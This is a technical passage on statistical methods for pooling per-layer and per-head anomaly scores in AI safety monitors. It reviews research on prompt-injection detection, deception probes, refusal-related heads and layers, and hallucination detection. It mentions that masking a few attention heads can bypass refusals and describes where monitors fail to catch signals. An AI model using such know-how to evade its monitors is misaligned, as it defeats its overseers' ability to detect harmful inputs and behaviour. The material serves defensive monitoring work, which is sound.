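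The Simes test can raise an alarm that the Bonferroni correction would miss when several components agree. Suppose five of 100 components each have a p-value of 0.0004 (a z-score of about 3.35). None reaches the Bonferroni threshold, but the fifth smallest p-value only has to be below 0.0005, so the Simes test raises the alarm with a pooled p-value of 0.8%. Such clusters are rare among independent components but more common when components carry copies of the same evidence, as neighbouring layers often do. If all 100 scores are identical, the Simes p-value equals the p-value they share, while the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 100.

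### Allowing for any kind of dependence

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for a certain kind of positive dependence, which includes normal scores with a correlation of 0.3. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it holds under any dependence if all the thresholds are divided by

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K,$$

which is 5.19 for 100 components. The threshold for the fifth smallest p-value then drops from 0.0005 to about 0.0001, and the five p-values of 0.0004 no longer trigger the alarm.

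The correction also raises the z-score that one component needs to trigger the alarm by itself from 3.72 to 4.12, which lowers detection of the sparse signal from 90% to 81%. The Bonferroni rule is also valid under any dependence, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli version improves on it only if at least six of the 100 components agree. The minimum is five for 32 layers and eight for 1,024 heads.

A developer who calibrates the pooled score can ignore the correction. Dividing every threshold by 5.19 is the same as multiplying every Simes p-value by 5.19, which doesn't change how inputs rank. The corrected and uncorrected tests therefore raise the alarm on the same inputs once the developer sets each cut-off from benign calibration inputs. Calibrating the maximum in the same way also removes much of the Simes test's advantage over Bonferroni for correlated components.

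### The test on image classifiers

Magesh and colleagues built their detector on the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, because its scores are highly dependent. It computes a conformal p-value for each score and raises the alarm if, for some $i$,

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{C(K)\,K}, \qquad C(K) = (1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1j .$$

The factor $1+\epsilon$ is a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set. If the set is large enough, the theorem guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the false-positive rate for that particular set is at most $\alpha$. The proof first bounds the alarm's false-positive rate by a weighted sum of the rates at which each score crosses each threshold. It then uses the fact that each of these rates follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets to calculate how large the set must be for all $K^2$ rates to stay within the margin simultaneously.

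For 11 scores, a 10% false-positive rate and $\epsilon = 1$, the theorem's condition requires about 10,600 calibration images to give 90% confidence. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000. That is just about enough with $\epsilon = 2$, but then every threshold is nine times stricter than in the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The false-positive rates they measured stayed below the theoretical limit, sometimes well below it. However, the calibration images came from the training dataset, and a network may respond differently to images it has trained on than to new ones.

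The detector pools 11 scores for the classifier ResNet34 and 9 for DenseNet. Most come in pairs, with a Mahalanobis score and a Gram score for each of several layers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a layer's activations are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how activations normally vary. The Gram score measures how far the correlations between a layer's channels fall outside the range seen in training. The last score, called energy, uses only the network's final output.

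Magesh and colleagues tested detectors on a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using four sets of unfamiliar images. At a 10% false-positive rate, the pooled detector found between 97.0% and 98.0% of these images. An existing method that sums the five Gram scores found between 92.3% and 96.0%, so pooling improved on it by between one and five percentage points. The energy score alone, the weakest baseline, found between 73.2% and 81.2%.

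Their tables also allow a fairer test of the pooling rule itself, because they include the Benjamini-Hochberg method applied to the same five Gram scores that the older method sums. These are the detection rates for ResNet34 across the four anomaly sets:

| Training images | Sum of Gram scores | Benjamini-Hochberg on the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3–96.0% | 92.6–96.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.6–97.5% | 92.4–97.7% |
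| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.6–83.2% | 53.7–74.4% |

The rules are practically tied in the first two rows, but the sum is clearly better in the third, by 8 to 29 points depending on the anomaly set. The good results on CIFAR-10 therefore come mainly from pooling different kinds of score rather than from how the detector pools them.

Magesh and colleagues tested a majority vote under the name "naive averaging" and concluded that it works badly. Each score counts as a vote if it exceeds its own threshold, and the alarm goes off if at least half of the scores do. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, this rule detected between 81% and 91% of the unfamiliar images. The rule ignores how far a score exceeds its threshold, so an extreme score counts for no more than a borderline one, and a signal in only a minority of layers can't set off the alarm. The result is a good argument against voting but provides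 little evidence about averaging z-scores.

In line with the theory, the Benjamini-Hochberg method detected more than Bonferroni on CIFAR-10, by about one percentage point with ResNet34 and by 1.3 to 3.4 points with DenseNet. The experiments used a 10% false-positive rate, which is high for a production alarm, and they don't show whether the advantage would hold at 1%.

### The same algorithm for hallucinations

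*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) applies the algorithm to language models to recognise questions that a model is likely to answer confidently but wrongly. The model answers each question 20 times, and four scores measure in different ways how much the answers disagree. The scores don't use the network's internal activations, because these take a lot of computation to process and are unavailable for closed models.

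The experiments tested four models on two question-answering datasets. At a 10% false-positive rate, the pooled alarm had the highest detection rate in three of the eight combinations, was never the worst, and was never more than 4.5 points below the best single score. The single scores were less dependable. For DeepSeek-v2-Lite, a score based on shared wording had the highest detection rate on one dataset, at 72.8%, but detected only 45.2% on the other, where the pooled alarm detected 90.9%.

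So pooling the four scores helps a developer who doesn't know which one suits the task avoid some very bad outcomes. A developer who does know gains little from the other three, because even where the pooled alarm beat the best single score, it led by only about one point.

The theorem's guarantee didn't apply in these experiments because the calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small, as Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge. They adjusted the thresholds empirically to reach the 10% rate. Enlarging the set to 3,000 by mixing the two datasets improved detection slightly in most cases. The labels were also approximate. A question counted as safe if at least 18 of the 20 answers overlapped enough with the wording of a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could count as a hallucination.

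### What the flagged components tell an investigator

Unlike a mean or a Fisher sum, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure produces a list of components along with the alarm. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several such procedures on image classifiers and presents its framework's ability to identify the layer that detects the anomaly as an advantage.

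The list of flagged scores is informative when collected over many inputs. Magesh and colleagues counted how often each score was flagged for each set of unfamiliar images. In the ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis scores of layers 2, 3 and 5 were often flagged for three of the sets but seldom for the house numbers, which more often triggered the layer 4 score. An investigator could use such patterns to group incidents or to notice a new kind of attack that sets off an unfamiliar combination of layers.

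The list for a single alarm is much less reliable than a 1% false discovery rate suggests, because the rate is an average over all inputs, including the 99% of benign inputs for which the list is empty. When a benign input sets off the alarm, every component on its list is a false discovery. If most alarms are false, as they usually are when harmful inputs are rare, then most alarms come with lists made up entirely of false discoveries.

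Even on a harmful input, a flagged component may not be where the problem started. A small p-value means only that the component's score would be unusual for a benign input. If layer 10 adds something suspicious to the residual stream, layers 11 to 32 can all read it, and the procedure may flag any of them. To find out whether a layer affects the model's behaviour, an investigator would have to change that layer's activations and check whether the output changes.

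Whether a component is flagged also depends on the other components. With 100 components and a 1% target, a p-value of 0.004 is far too large to flag a component on its own, but it is small enough if 39 other components have smaller p-values. An unusual topic that raises all the scores together can therefore cause dozens of components to be flagged.

The components can contain a signal even when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags none of them. The mean nearly always detects the diffuse signal, but the procedure usually flags nothing on it, and otherwise tends to flag a single component. An alarm can therefore be right about a diffuse signal even when no one can identify which components carry it.

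### Many inputs at once

False discovery rate control is more useful after pooling, when each input has a single p-value and reviewers have to decide which inputs to read. In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful inputs among a million, a 1% false-positive rate produced about 10,000 false alarms. If the inputs are conversations and the alarm catches 90 of the harmful ones, 99.1% of the flagged conversations are harmless. At five minutes per review, reviewers spend about 840 hours finding 90 harmful conversations.

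Running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the million p-values limits this waste directly. With a 10% target, on average at most one flagged conversation in ten is benign. The price is a much lower detection rate, because the procedure has to use a far stricter threshold. If the pooled scores follow a bell curve and harmful conversations shift it upward by a fixed amount, the results are roughly these:

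| Policy | Harmful conversations found | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 9,999 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 50% target | 36 | 36 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% target | 15 | 2 |

The 50% target is probably the better of the two for a safety team. It adds 55 reviews and finds 21 more harmful conversations, and a wasted review does much less harm than a missed attack. The 10% or 5% targets common in science make sense when a flag has immediate consequences, such as suspending an account.

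Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give a condition that shows how good a detector has to be. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, the detection rate at the chosen threshold must exceed the false-positive rate by a factor of at least

$$1 + \frac{1/\alpha - 1}{\pi}.$$

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the target false discovery rate is 10%, the detection rate must be about 90,000 times the false alarm rate. A detector that finds 90% of harmful conversations could make only one false alarm per 100,000 benign conversations. AUROC hardly depends on performance at such thresholds, and Hennhöfer and Preisach show that detectors with the same AUROC can have detection rates that differ by tens of percentage points.

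The calibration set can rule out success before the detector's quality even matters. With $n$ calibration inputs and $m$ test inputs, the procedure can flag a group of $k$ only if the smallest possible conformal p-value, $1/(n+1)$, is at most $\alpha k/m$. If a perfect detector gives all $m_1$ harmful inputs the smallest possible p-value, they can set off the procedure by themselves only when

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{m}{\alpha\, m_1}.$$

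For the million conversations and a 10% target, a perfect detector would need about 100,000 calibration inputs, and the bell-curve detector in the table would need about 600,000. With 10,000, which is enough for a stable single threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate, even a perfect detector would typically flag nothing. At least 1,000 conversations would have to share the smallest p-value before the procedure flagged any, and typically only about 200 would, made up of the 100 harmful ones and 100 benign ones that scored high by chance.

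Splitting the traffic into smaller batches doesn't help if harmful inputs remain equally rare, because the formula depends on the ratio of $m$ to $m_1$. A first filter that takes little compute and removes most benign traffic would raise the share of harmful inputs in what remains, which helps. The developer then has to calibrate on benign inputs that passed the same filter.

Whether a conversation is flagged also depends on the others in the batch. If someone sends 10,000 blatantly harmful requests on the same day, the procedure flags them all, which raises its threshold from a p-value of about 0.000002 to about 0.001. It then also flags about 1,100 benign conversations, still within 10% of all flags, and finds 71 of the original 100 harmful ones instead of 15. A benign conversation with a p-value of 0.0005 is now flagged only because of the extra harmful requests. An operator who has to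 treat users consistently may prefer a fixed threshold.

### Does a shared calibration set break the guarantee?

Sharing a calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs correlated. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this correlation as the main challenge of the approach.

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Stephen Bates, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are positively dependent in a way that still lets the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure control the false discovery rate, although Fisher's rule fails under the same conditions. The proof requires the benign inputs to be independent of each other, so it covers different conversations but not different layers of one conversation, as Magesh and colleagues point out.

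Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For operators who want assurance about their particular set, Bates and colleagues developed an adjustment that makes the p-values larger. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the operator needs four to five times as many calibration inputs to reach the same minimum.

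They tested both versions on seven standard datasets, with up to 2,000 calibration points and a target rate of 20%. The detector was an isolation forest, and to gain some power, the procedure also estimated the share of benign inputs. On credit-card transactions, the average false discovery rate was 19.1% and the procedure found 67.9% of the frauds. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure any discoveries, and detection on the other datasets ranged from 98.1% on space shuttle data to zero on a collection of object images. The average false discovery rate never exceeded its target by more than 0.2 percentage points.

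The stronger guarantee cost little on the credit-card data, where detection fell to 61.1%. On handwritten digits it fell from 41.7% to 9.6%.

These results are much better than real traffic would give, because 10% of the inputs in every test set were outliers. In the full credit-card dataset, 492 of about 285,000 transactions (0.17%) are fraudulent. A test set of 2,000 transactions with that share would contain three or four frauds. By Hennhöfer and Preisach's formula, the procedure could not flag any transaction unless at least five had the smallest possible p-value, so it would often flag none.

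Bates and colleagues also pooled across inputs. They simulated batches of ten points, and half the points in each bad batch were outliers. Fisher's rule found nearly all of the bad batches, while the Simes test and the harmonic mean found none. Those two methods respond mainly to a few extreme p-values, but here the evidence consisted of several moderate ones, and with 1,000 calibration points no p-value could be very extreme. For a batch of related inputs with many weak signs of trouble, a sum like Fisher's is the better choice, provided the operator corrects it for the shared calibration set.

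### An unending stream

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can flag anything, but a monitor may have to decide about each conversation as it arrives. Rerunning the procedure as p-values accumulate would keep changing earlier decisions, according to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022), which reviews the alternatives. Leaving the p-values uncorrected is also unsafe. In the paper's simulation of testing at the 5% level, the false discovery rate reached 65% when 1% of the hypotheses were real signals.

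The simplest online method divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. Because the stream of tests is endless, the threshold shrinks towards zero and the monitor eventually stops detecting anything. Foster and Stine's *alpha-investing* (2008) avoids this by adding to the budget after every discovery, though every test still uses some of it. The addition is allowed because a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding the target share.

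LORD++, which Robertson and colleagues describe as the online counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg, sets the threshold $\alpha_t$ for test $t$ so that after $R(t)$ discoveries

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j}{\max(R(t),1)} \le \alpha .$$

The numerator is an upper estimate of the number of false discoveries so far. The rule spreads each reward over later tests, with most of it going to the tests soon after a discovery, so the monitor is more sensitive just after it flags something.

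The inequality also shows that rare signals remain a problem in streaming. With a 10% target and one discovery per 10,000 conversations, the average threshold can be at most $0.1/10{,}000$, or 0.00001. P-values that small again require on the order of 100,000 calibration inputs. Two refinements, SAFFRON and ADDIS, can detect more by estimating how many hypotheses are true signals, but that estimate helps mainly when signals make up 10% or 20% of the stream. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents rules designed for extremely rare anomalies, which makes them a more natural starting point for a safety monitor.

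Rebjock and colleagues also allow for dependence between successive tests, which the standard proofs don't. This matters for an alarm because conversations from one user often arrive close together and resemble each other. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to positive dependence between nearby tests, but a shared calibration set links all the p-values in the stream, however far apart they are.

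For alarms that need an immediate response, a fixed threshold on the pooled score is easier to explain and always gives the same result for the same input. An operator can still run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on each day's conversations to choose which ones reviewers should read, if the calibration set is large enough for the procedure to flag anything.

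## Measurements of whether safety signals sit in a few heads or across many layers

In theory, the maximum works well when a harmful input shifts a few components, and a mean or Fisher's sum works well when it shifts many. Published results seem to conflict on which case is typical of language models, partly because researchers mean different things when they say where a signal is located.

### Decodable, causal or unusual

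A property is *decodable* from a component if a probe can detect it there. A component is *causal* for a behaviour if removing or altering it changes the behaviour. A component is *unusual* on a particular input if its score on that input falls outside its range on benign inputs. The best pooling rule depends on how many components are unusual at once, but most studies measure decodability or causality instead.

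These measurements can disagree. A probe may read information that the model never uses. Every refusal may depend on a head that is just as active on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, so removing the head would disrupt refusals, but its score would not help detect harmful prompts. And if each attack disturbs a different handful of heads, an average over many attacks will show changes spread across many heads, even though each attack affects only a few.

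In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe can decode with those that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements, and examined an existing probe that recognises true statements from layer 20 activations. They ranked 16,384 features from a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation down into many learned features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

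Removing features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the rates were 12% for features high in both rankings, 8.5% for those high only for the probe, and 1% for random features. The order was the same, but the gap between the first two groups was smaller.

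The probe's weights were a poor guide because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active. Choosing 16 features by both weight and activity changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). A ranking of components by probe weights should at least account for how much each component varies.

### Heads that matter for refusal

The usual causal test switches off one attention head at a time. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a 2024 method of this kind by Zhou and colleagues, which measures how much the probability of refusing a harmful prompt drops without each head. A greedy search then builds a set of important heads, and the set is often small. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also reports that masking a small set of heads can bypass a model's refusals.

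Zhou and colleagues' score counts any increase in refusal as zero, so it can't identify heads that work against refusing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads suppress refusal in models that reason at length before answering. If a monitor scores each head by how strongly it pushes towards refusal and simply adds the scores, these heads can cancel out others.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured decodability and causality in the same models. These models accept images and text and have 1,024 heads in their language part. The researchers trained a probe on each head to recognise malicious prompts. More than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy when the probes were trained on 10% of the dataset, but only a small subset did with two training examples.

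The number of "safety heads" that probes find depends heavily on the amount of training data. A probe trained on many examples can detect a weak difference among a head's other activity, while a probe trained on two examples succeeds only if the difference dominates that activity.

Zheng and colleagues then switched off the 32 heads with the best two-example probes. The refusal rate fell by 15%, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. Although hundreds of heads could decode the danger, removing about 3% of them noticeably weakened refusal. For images with adversarial noise, removing 32 heads raised the attack success rate only from 65% to 70%, but removing 64 raised it to 93%.

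The selected heads also worked on new data, though less well. A classifier trained on their activations from one benchmark reached 88.6% accuracy on another, about ten points below a classifier trained on the second benchmark. As Zheng and colleagues added more heads, accuracy kept rising on the first benchmark, but on the second it peaked at 16 to 40 heads and then fell.

This is good evidence for using a few heads in a trained classifier, but weaker evidence that the other heads carry no signal, because each added head also gives the classifier more weights to overfit. Li and colleagues' experiment on truthfulness, in which all the heads together did barely better than the best one, also left open whether the other heads carry signal.

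### Heads that respond to prompt injection

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model processes, such as an email. *Attention Tracker* (2024) detects these injections by measuring how much of the attention in selected heads goes to the user's instruction. The average over those heads falls if the injected text draws attention away.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, spell out how the method selects heads. For each head, it computes the share of attention that goes to the instruction rather than the data, on synthetic benign and malicious prompts. If these shares have means $\mu_b$ and $\mu_m$ and standard deviations $s_b$ and $s_m$, the method keeps the head when

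$$\mu_b - \mu_m > 4\,(s_b + s_m).$$

This test is so strict that, if the shares follow a bell curve, a single head that passes could separate the synthetic prompts with about three errors in 100,000.

Even so, detection using the selected heads was close to chance on more realistic data for most of the five model families. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on 51 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents read injected instructions in their tools' output. These outputs are long and structured, which undermines the assumption that a drop in attention to the original instruction indicates an attack. Learning a separate weight for every head improved results on agent benchmarks, but transfer to AgentDojo remained difficult. The learned weights also worked better when they ignored correlations between heads, which fits the earlier warning about estimating large covariance matrices.

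Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got much better results from the same method. They applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, again selecting the heads with synthetic attacks. The test used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 benign prompts with the same layout. Gupta and Tembey separated attacks that the model obeyed from attacks that it ignored, and compared the heads with PIShield, a probe on the last token of the prompt at one layer. These are the AUROCs:

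| Model and method | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, selected heads | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen, last-token probe | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma, selected heads | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma, last-token probe | 0.821 | 0.980 |

A model has to use information from the attacker's text to obey an injected instruction, and the selected heads pick up the flow of that information. The last-token probe learned to detect injections whether or not the model obeys them. The best signal to use therefore depends on whether the alarm should catch every attempted attack or only those that work.

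The two studies also suggest that whether a selection of heads carries over to new data depends on the prompts' layout. The selection worked when the benign and malicious prompts had the same clear layout, and failed when the layout itself changed where the model directs its attention.

### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) identifies a few adjacent layers in the middle of the network as crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the underlying comparison, measuring the cosine similarity between the activations of two normal prompts and between those of a normal and a malicious prompt. The two kinds of pair have similar scores in the early layers, but a gap opens quickly from the middle layers on and then stabilises.

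Cosine similarity is too crude to support the paper's conclusion that the early layers can't identify malicious content. Suppose malicious content changes an activation by 5% of its length, at right angles to it. The similarity drops only from 1 to about 0.999. If normal activations vary by 1% of their length in that direction, a probe can still detect the change almost perfectly.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) supports this objection, because simple classifiers could recognise malicious inputs from early layers. The link between this early signal and refusal formed in the middle layers, and only in models with safety training. The middle layers may therefore be where the model starts to act on information it computed earlier.

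Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights cause refusals by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In the larger test, on a Qwen-based model, copying all the multilayer perceptrons restored 61 of 100 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8.

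This result and the head-ablation studies could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because attention heads may be necessary for refusal without being sufficient. The heads may supply information that the perceptrons need to produce a refusal. Removing the heads would then break the behaviour, but adding them without the right perceptrons wouldn't restore it.

Zong and colleagues also searched for the best group of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six combinations of model and benchmark. This is weaker evidence for a small set of safety layers than it seems, because in two of the six, that block tied with others on refusals and came first only on the number of other safe answers. In the larger test, it restored only 13 refusals by itself, while six blocks together restored 64. Adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. Refusal therefore depends on interactions across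 much of the network, even if the middle layers contribute most.

The useful layers can also differ between two models with similar behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies a probe for hostile intent to two versions of Gemma 3 4B, both fine-tuned to be selectively hostile. In layers 17 to 24, the probe flagged one version 100% of the time and the other never. In layers 25 to 33, it flagged them 78% and 64% of the time, but flagged the original, non-hostile model 100% of the time. Averaging over all these layers would mix scores that detect one hostile model with scores that flag the non-hostile model more often than either hostile one.

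Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes, while the instructions used to create the training data explained 70.6%. But the comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, so it doesn't show whether other layers would perform similarly to these three.

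### How many directions a deception signal needs

A signal can also be spread over several directions within one layer's activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studies this in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. Yet ordinary linear probes, which also read a single direction, reached at least 0.998 on the same kind of clean data.

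The "one direction" in this test is the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. That variation may have nothing to do with deception. A trained probe can combine several components into one better direction. The result therefore rules out the first principal component as a shortcut for finding the deception signal, but it doesn't show that clean data requires more than one direction.

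Probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to others, which is the better argument against one universal direction. They also failed when the style of the text changed. Adding several styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on unseen styles back to about 0.98, so narrow training data caused much of the weakness.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) looks for the principal components that let a probe work on a new dataset. A greedy search needed 7 to 14 of them, depending on the dataset. Ranking components by the original probe's weight times each component's standard deviation didn't find the same set. The components the probe relied on most were the ones that failed to transfer. Scaling weights by standard deviation therefore helps identify what a probe uses, but a developer still needs new data to find out what generalises.

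Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception and 7 harmless controls, and the scores fell into five correlated clusters. This suggests that there is more than one signal, but fewer than the 16 types of deception. Within one cluster, which included evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlations between probes ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so adding up six such scores gives little more evidence than one.

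None of this shows that a signal is spread across layers or heads, because the number of directions that represent a signal doesn't determine how many layers carry it. For example, ten directions can all lie within one layer's activations.

### One signal copied through many layers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows why a probe's success at every layer can be misleading. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. In four of the five, probes separated the two versions perfectly by layer 1, 2 or 3.

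But in a control experiment, probes also distinguished two versions fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from layer 1. Fine-tuning itself therefore produces a detectable signal, although its direction was largely different from that of the honesty signal. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC of the honesty direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. Adding this direction to the activations during text generation gave no reliable evidence that it affects honesty.

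The number of directions also varied by model. In the most separable layers of Llama and Qwen, nearly all the variation in activations lay along one direction, while in the Gemma 2 models it was spread over at least 60. This measure covers all variation in the activations, so it doesn't show how many directions separate honest from dishonest versions.

Probes are also likely to succeed at many layers because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream can remain available to later layers. If a warning signal enters the stream at layer 10 of 32 and persists, the monitor has 23 readings of the same signal. The results in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) fit this explanation. Across nine models, harmful prompts tended to stay on the unsafe side of the probes' boundaries from layer to layer, and movement between layers added little information. The best single layer had an average AUROC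 of 0.941, compared with 0.955 for the multi-layer method.

Suppose the signal raises all 23 scores by 2 standard deviations. If the noise is independent across layers, Stouffer's sum rises by $2\sqrt{23} = 9.6$ standard deviations, and the monitor catches practically every case. If the benign scores have a correlation of 0.9, the sum rises by only 2.1 standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the 23 layers together then detect 41% of cases, compared with 37% for one layer alone.

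To check how much a later layer adds to an earlier one, a developer can use benign inputs to fit a straight line that predicts the later layer's score from the earlier layer's, then subtract the prediction from the later score on every input. In the example, each layer's score has an AUROC of 0.92 by itself, but the remainder has an AUROC of only 0.63. If the remainder's AUROC were 0.5, the later score would be just a noisier copy of the earlier one.

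### Testing concentration on one's own data

Published results don't settle where the signal will be for a new model and a new kind of attack, but a developer with some known harmful inputs can measure it:

1. Convert each component's score to a z-score, using benign inputs. Divide the harmful inputs into a ranking set and a test set, and keep each type of attack entirely in one set.
2. On the ranking set, sort the components by their average z-score and mark the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
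3. On the test set, average the scores of the top components, of all the others, and of several random groups as small as the top group. Set a separate threshold for each average from fresh benign inputs, at the same false-positive rate, and compare detection rates.

The separate test set is essential because the top components in any ranking are there partly by luck. With 20 harmful inputs in the ranking set, the average z-score of a component that carries no signal still has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Among 1,024 independent components with no signal, the best would typically appear to have a shift of 0.7, which would disappear on new inputs.

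For 1,024 heads and a top group of eight, the results might look like this:

| Top 8 | Other 1,016 | Random 8 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near chance | Near chance | A sparse signal in the same few heads each time |
| High | High | High | Copies of a strong signal in most heads |
| Low | High | Low | A diffuse signal |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | No signal, or different heads on each input |

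Real results will often fall between these rows, and small test sets make the rows harder to tell apart. With 100 harmful inputs, a measured detection rate of 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The last row needs another check, because an average over fixed heads can't detect a signal that moves between heads. The check is to sort each harmful input's 1,024 scores from highest to lowest and compare them, rank by rank, with the sorted scores of benign inputs. The comparison is needed because even on benign inputs, the highest of 1,024 independent scores is typically about 3.2. If only the first few ranks are higher than on benign inputs, the signal sits in a few heads that differ from input to input. A maximum over all heads can still catch it, but a monitor that reads a fixed selection of heads will usually miss it.

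## Experiments with detectors that have seen only normal inputs

Some developers have no known harmful inputs, so they can't test whether an attack shifts many components or only a few, and they can't learn weights for combining the scores. They have to choose the pooling rule from theory, experience with other networks, or benign data alone.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and detectors for unfamiliar images. The results are old, and the networks are much simpler than a language model. They are still useful because several experiments keep the component scores fixed and change only the rule that combines them, which studies of language models rarely do.

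### How MaSF pools three times

A channel in an image classifier produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and a layer can have hundreds of channels. The detector MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher, reduces all of this to one p-value. Haroush and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

1. Within each channel, take the highest number in the grid. Compare it with the channel's values on training images of the class that the network predicts, which gives a two-sided p-value.
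2. Within each layer, combine the channels' p-values with the Simes test.
3. Across layers, add up the logarithms of the layers' p-values, as in Fisher's rule.
4. Compare the Fisher sum with the sums for held-out benign images to get the final p-value.

In the general framework behind MaSF, the detector recalibrates after every step. Without recalibration between the second and third steps, layers with many channels could dominate the sum, but MaSF can skip this recalibration because the Simes test already corrects for the number of channels and produces a p-value.

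Comparing an image only with its predicted class has a price. If the network misclassifies a benign image, the detector compares it with the wrong class and may find it very unusual. Haroush and colleagues prove that with a nominal false-positive rate of $\alpha$ and a classifier that is right with probability $a$, the true rate is at most

$$a\,\alpha + (1-a).$$

For a 95% accurate classifier and a 1% target, the limit is about 6%. A language-model monitor with separate calibration sets for topics such as coding and medicine would have the same problem whenever it assigned a prompt to the wrong topic. One remedy is to raise the alarm only if the image looks unusual for every class. Another is to set the threshold on benign images that include misclassified ones, as the benchmark below does.

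### Changing one rule at a time

The benchmark uses two kinds of network, ResNet34 and DenseNet, and trains each on three image collections. Every trained network then faces three unfamiliar collections, which makes 18 tests. These are the average detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Rule across layers | Rule across channels | Maximum within each channel | Mean within each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
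| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% | 80.1% |

MaSF is the combination at the top left. It scores only 1.1 points higher than using one rule at both levels, but its lead over Fisher's rule at both levels is consistent. MaSF detected more in ten of the 12 tests for which the paper lists both results, and less in one. Swapping the two rules, with Simes across layers and Fisher across channels, scores 6.3 points lower than MaSF.

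The pooling method within each channel matters at least as much. Taking the maximum over the image instead of the mean adds 5 to 10 points, regardless of which rules are applied afterward. Pooling over tokens in a language-model monitor involves a similar choice.

Haroush and colleagues infer from the success of Fisher's method across layers that abnormality tends to spread through the network. They suggest that the Simes test succeeds across channels either because the evidence is in a few channels or because the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum becomes uninformative.

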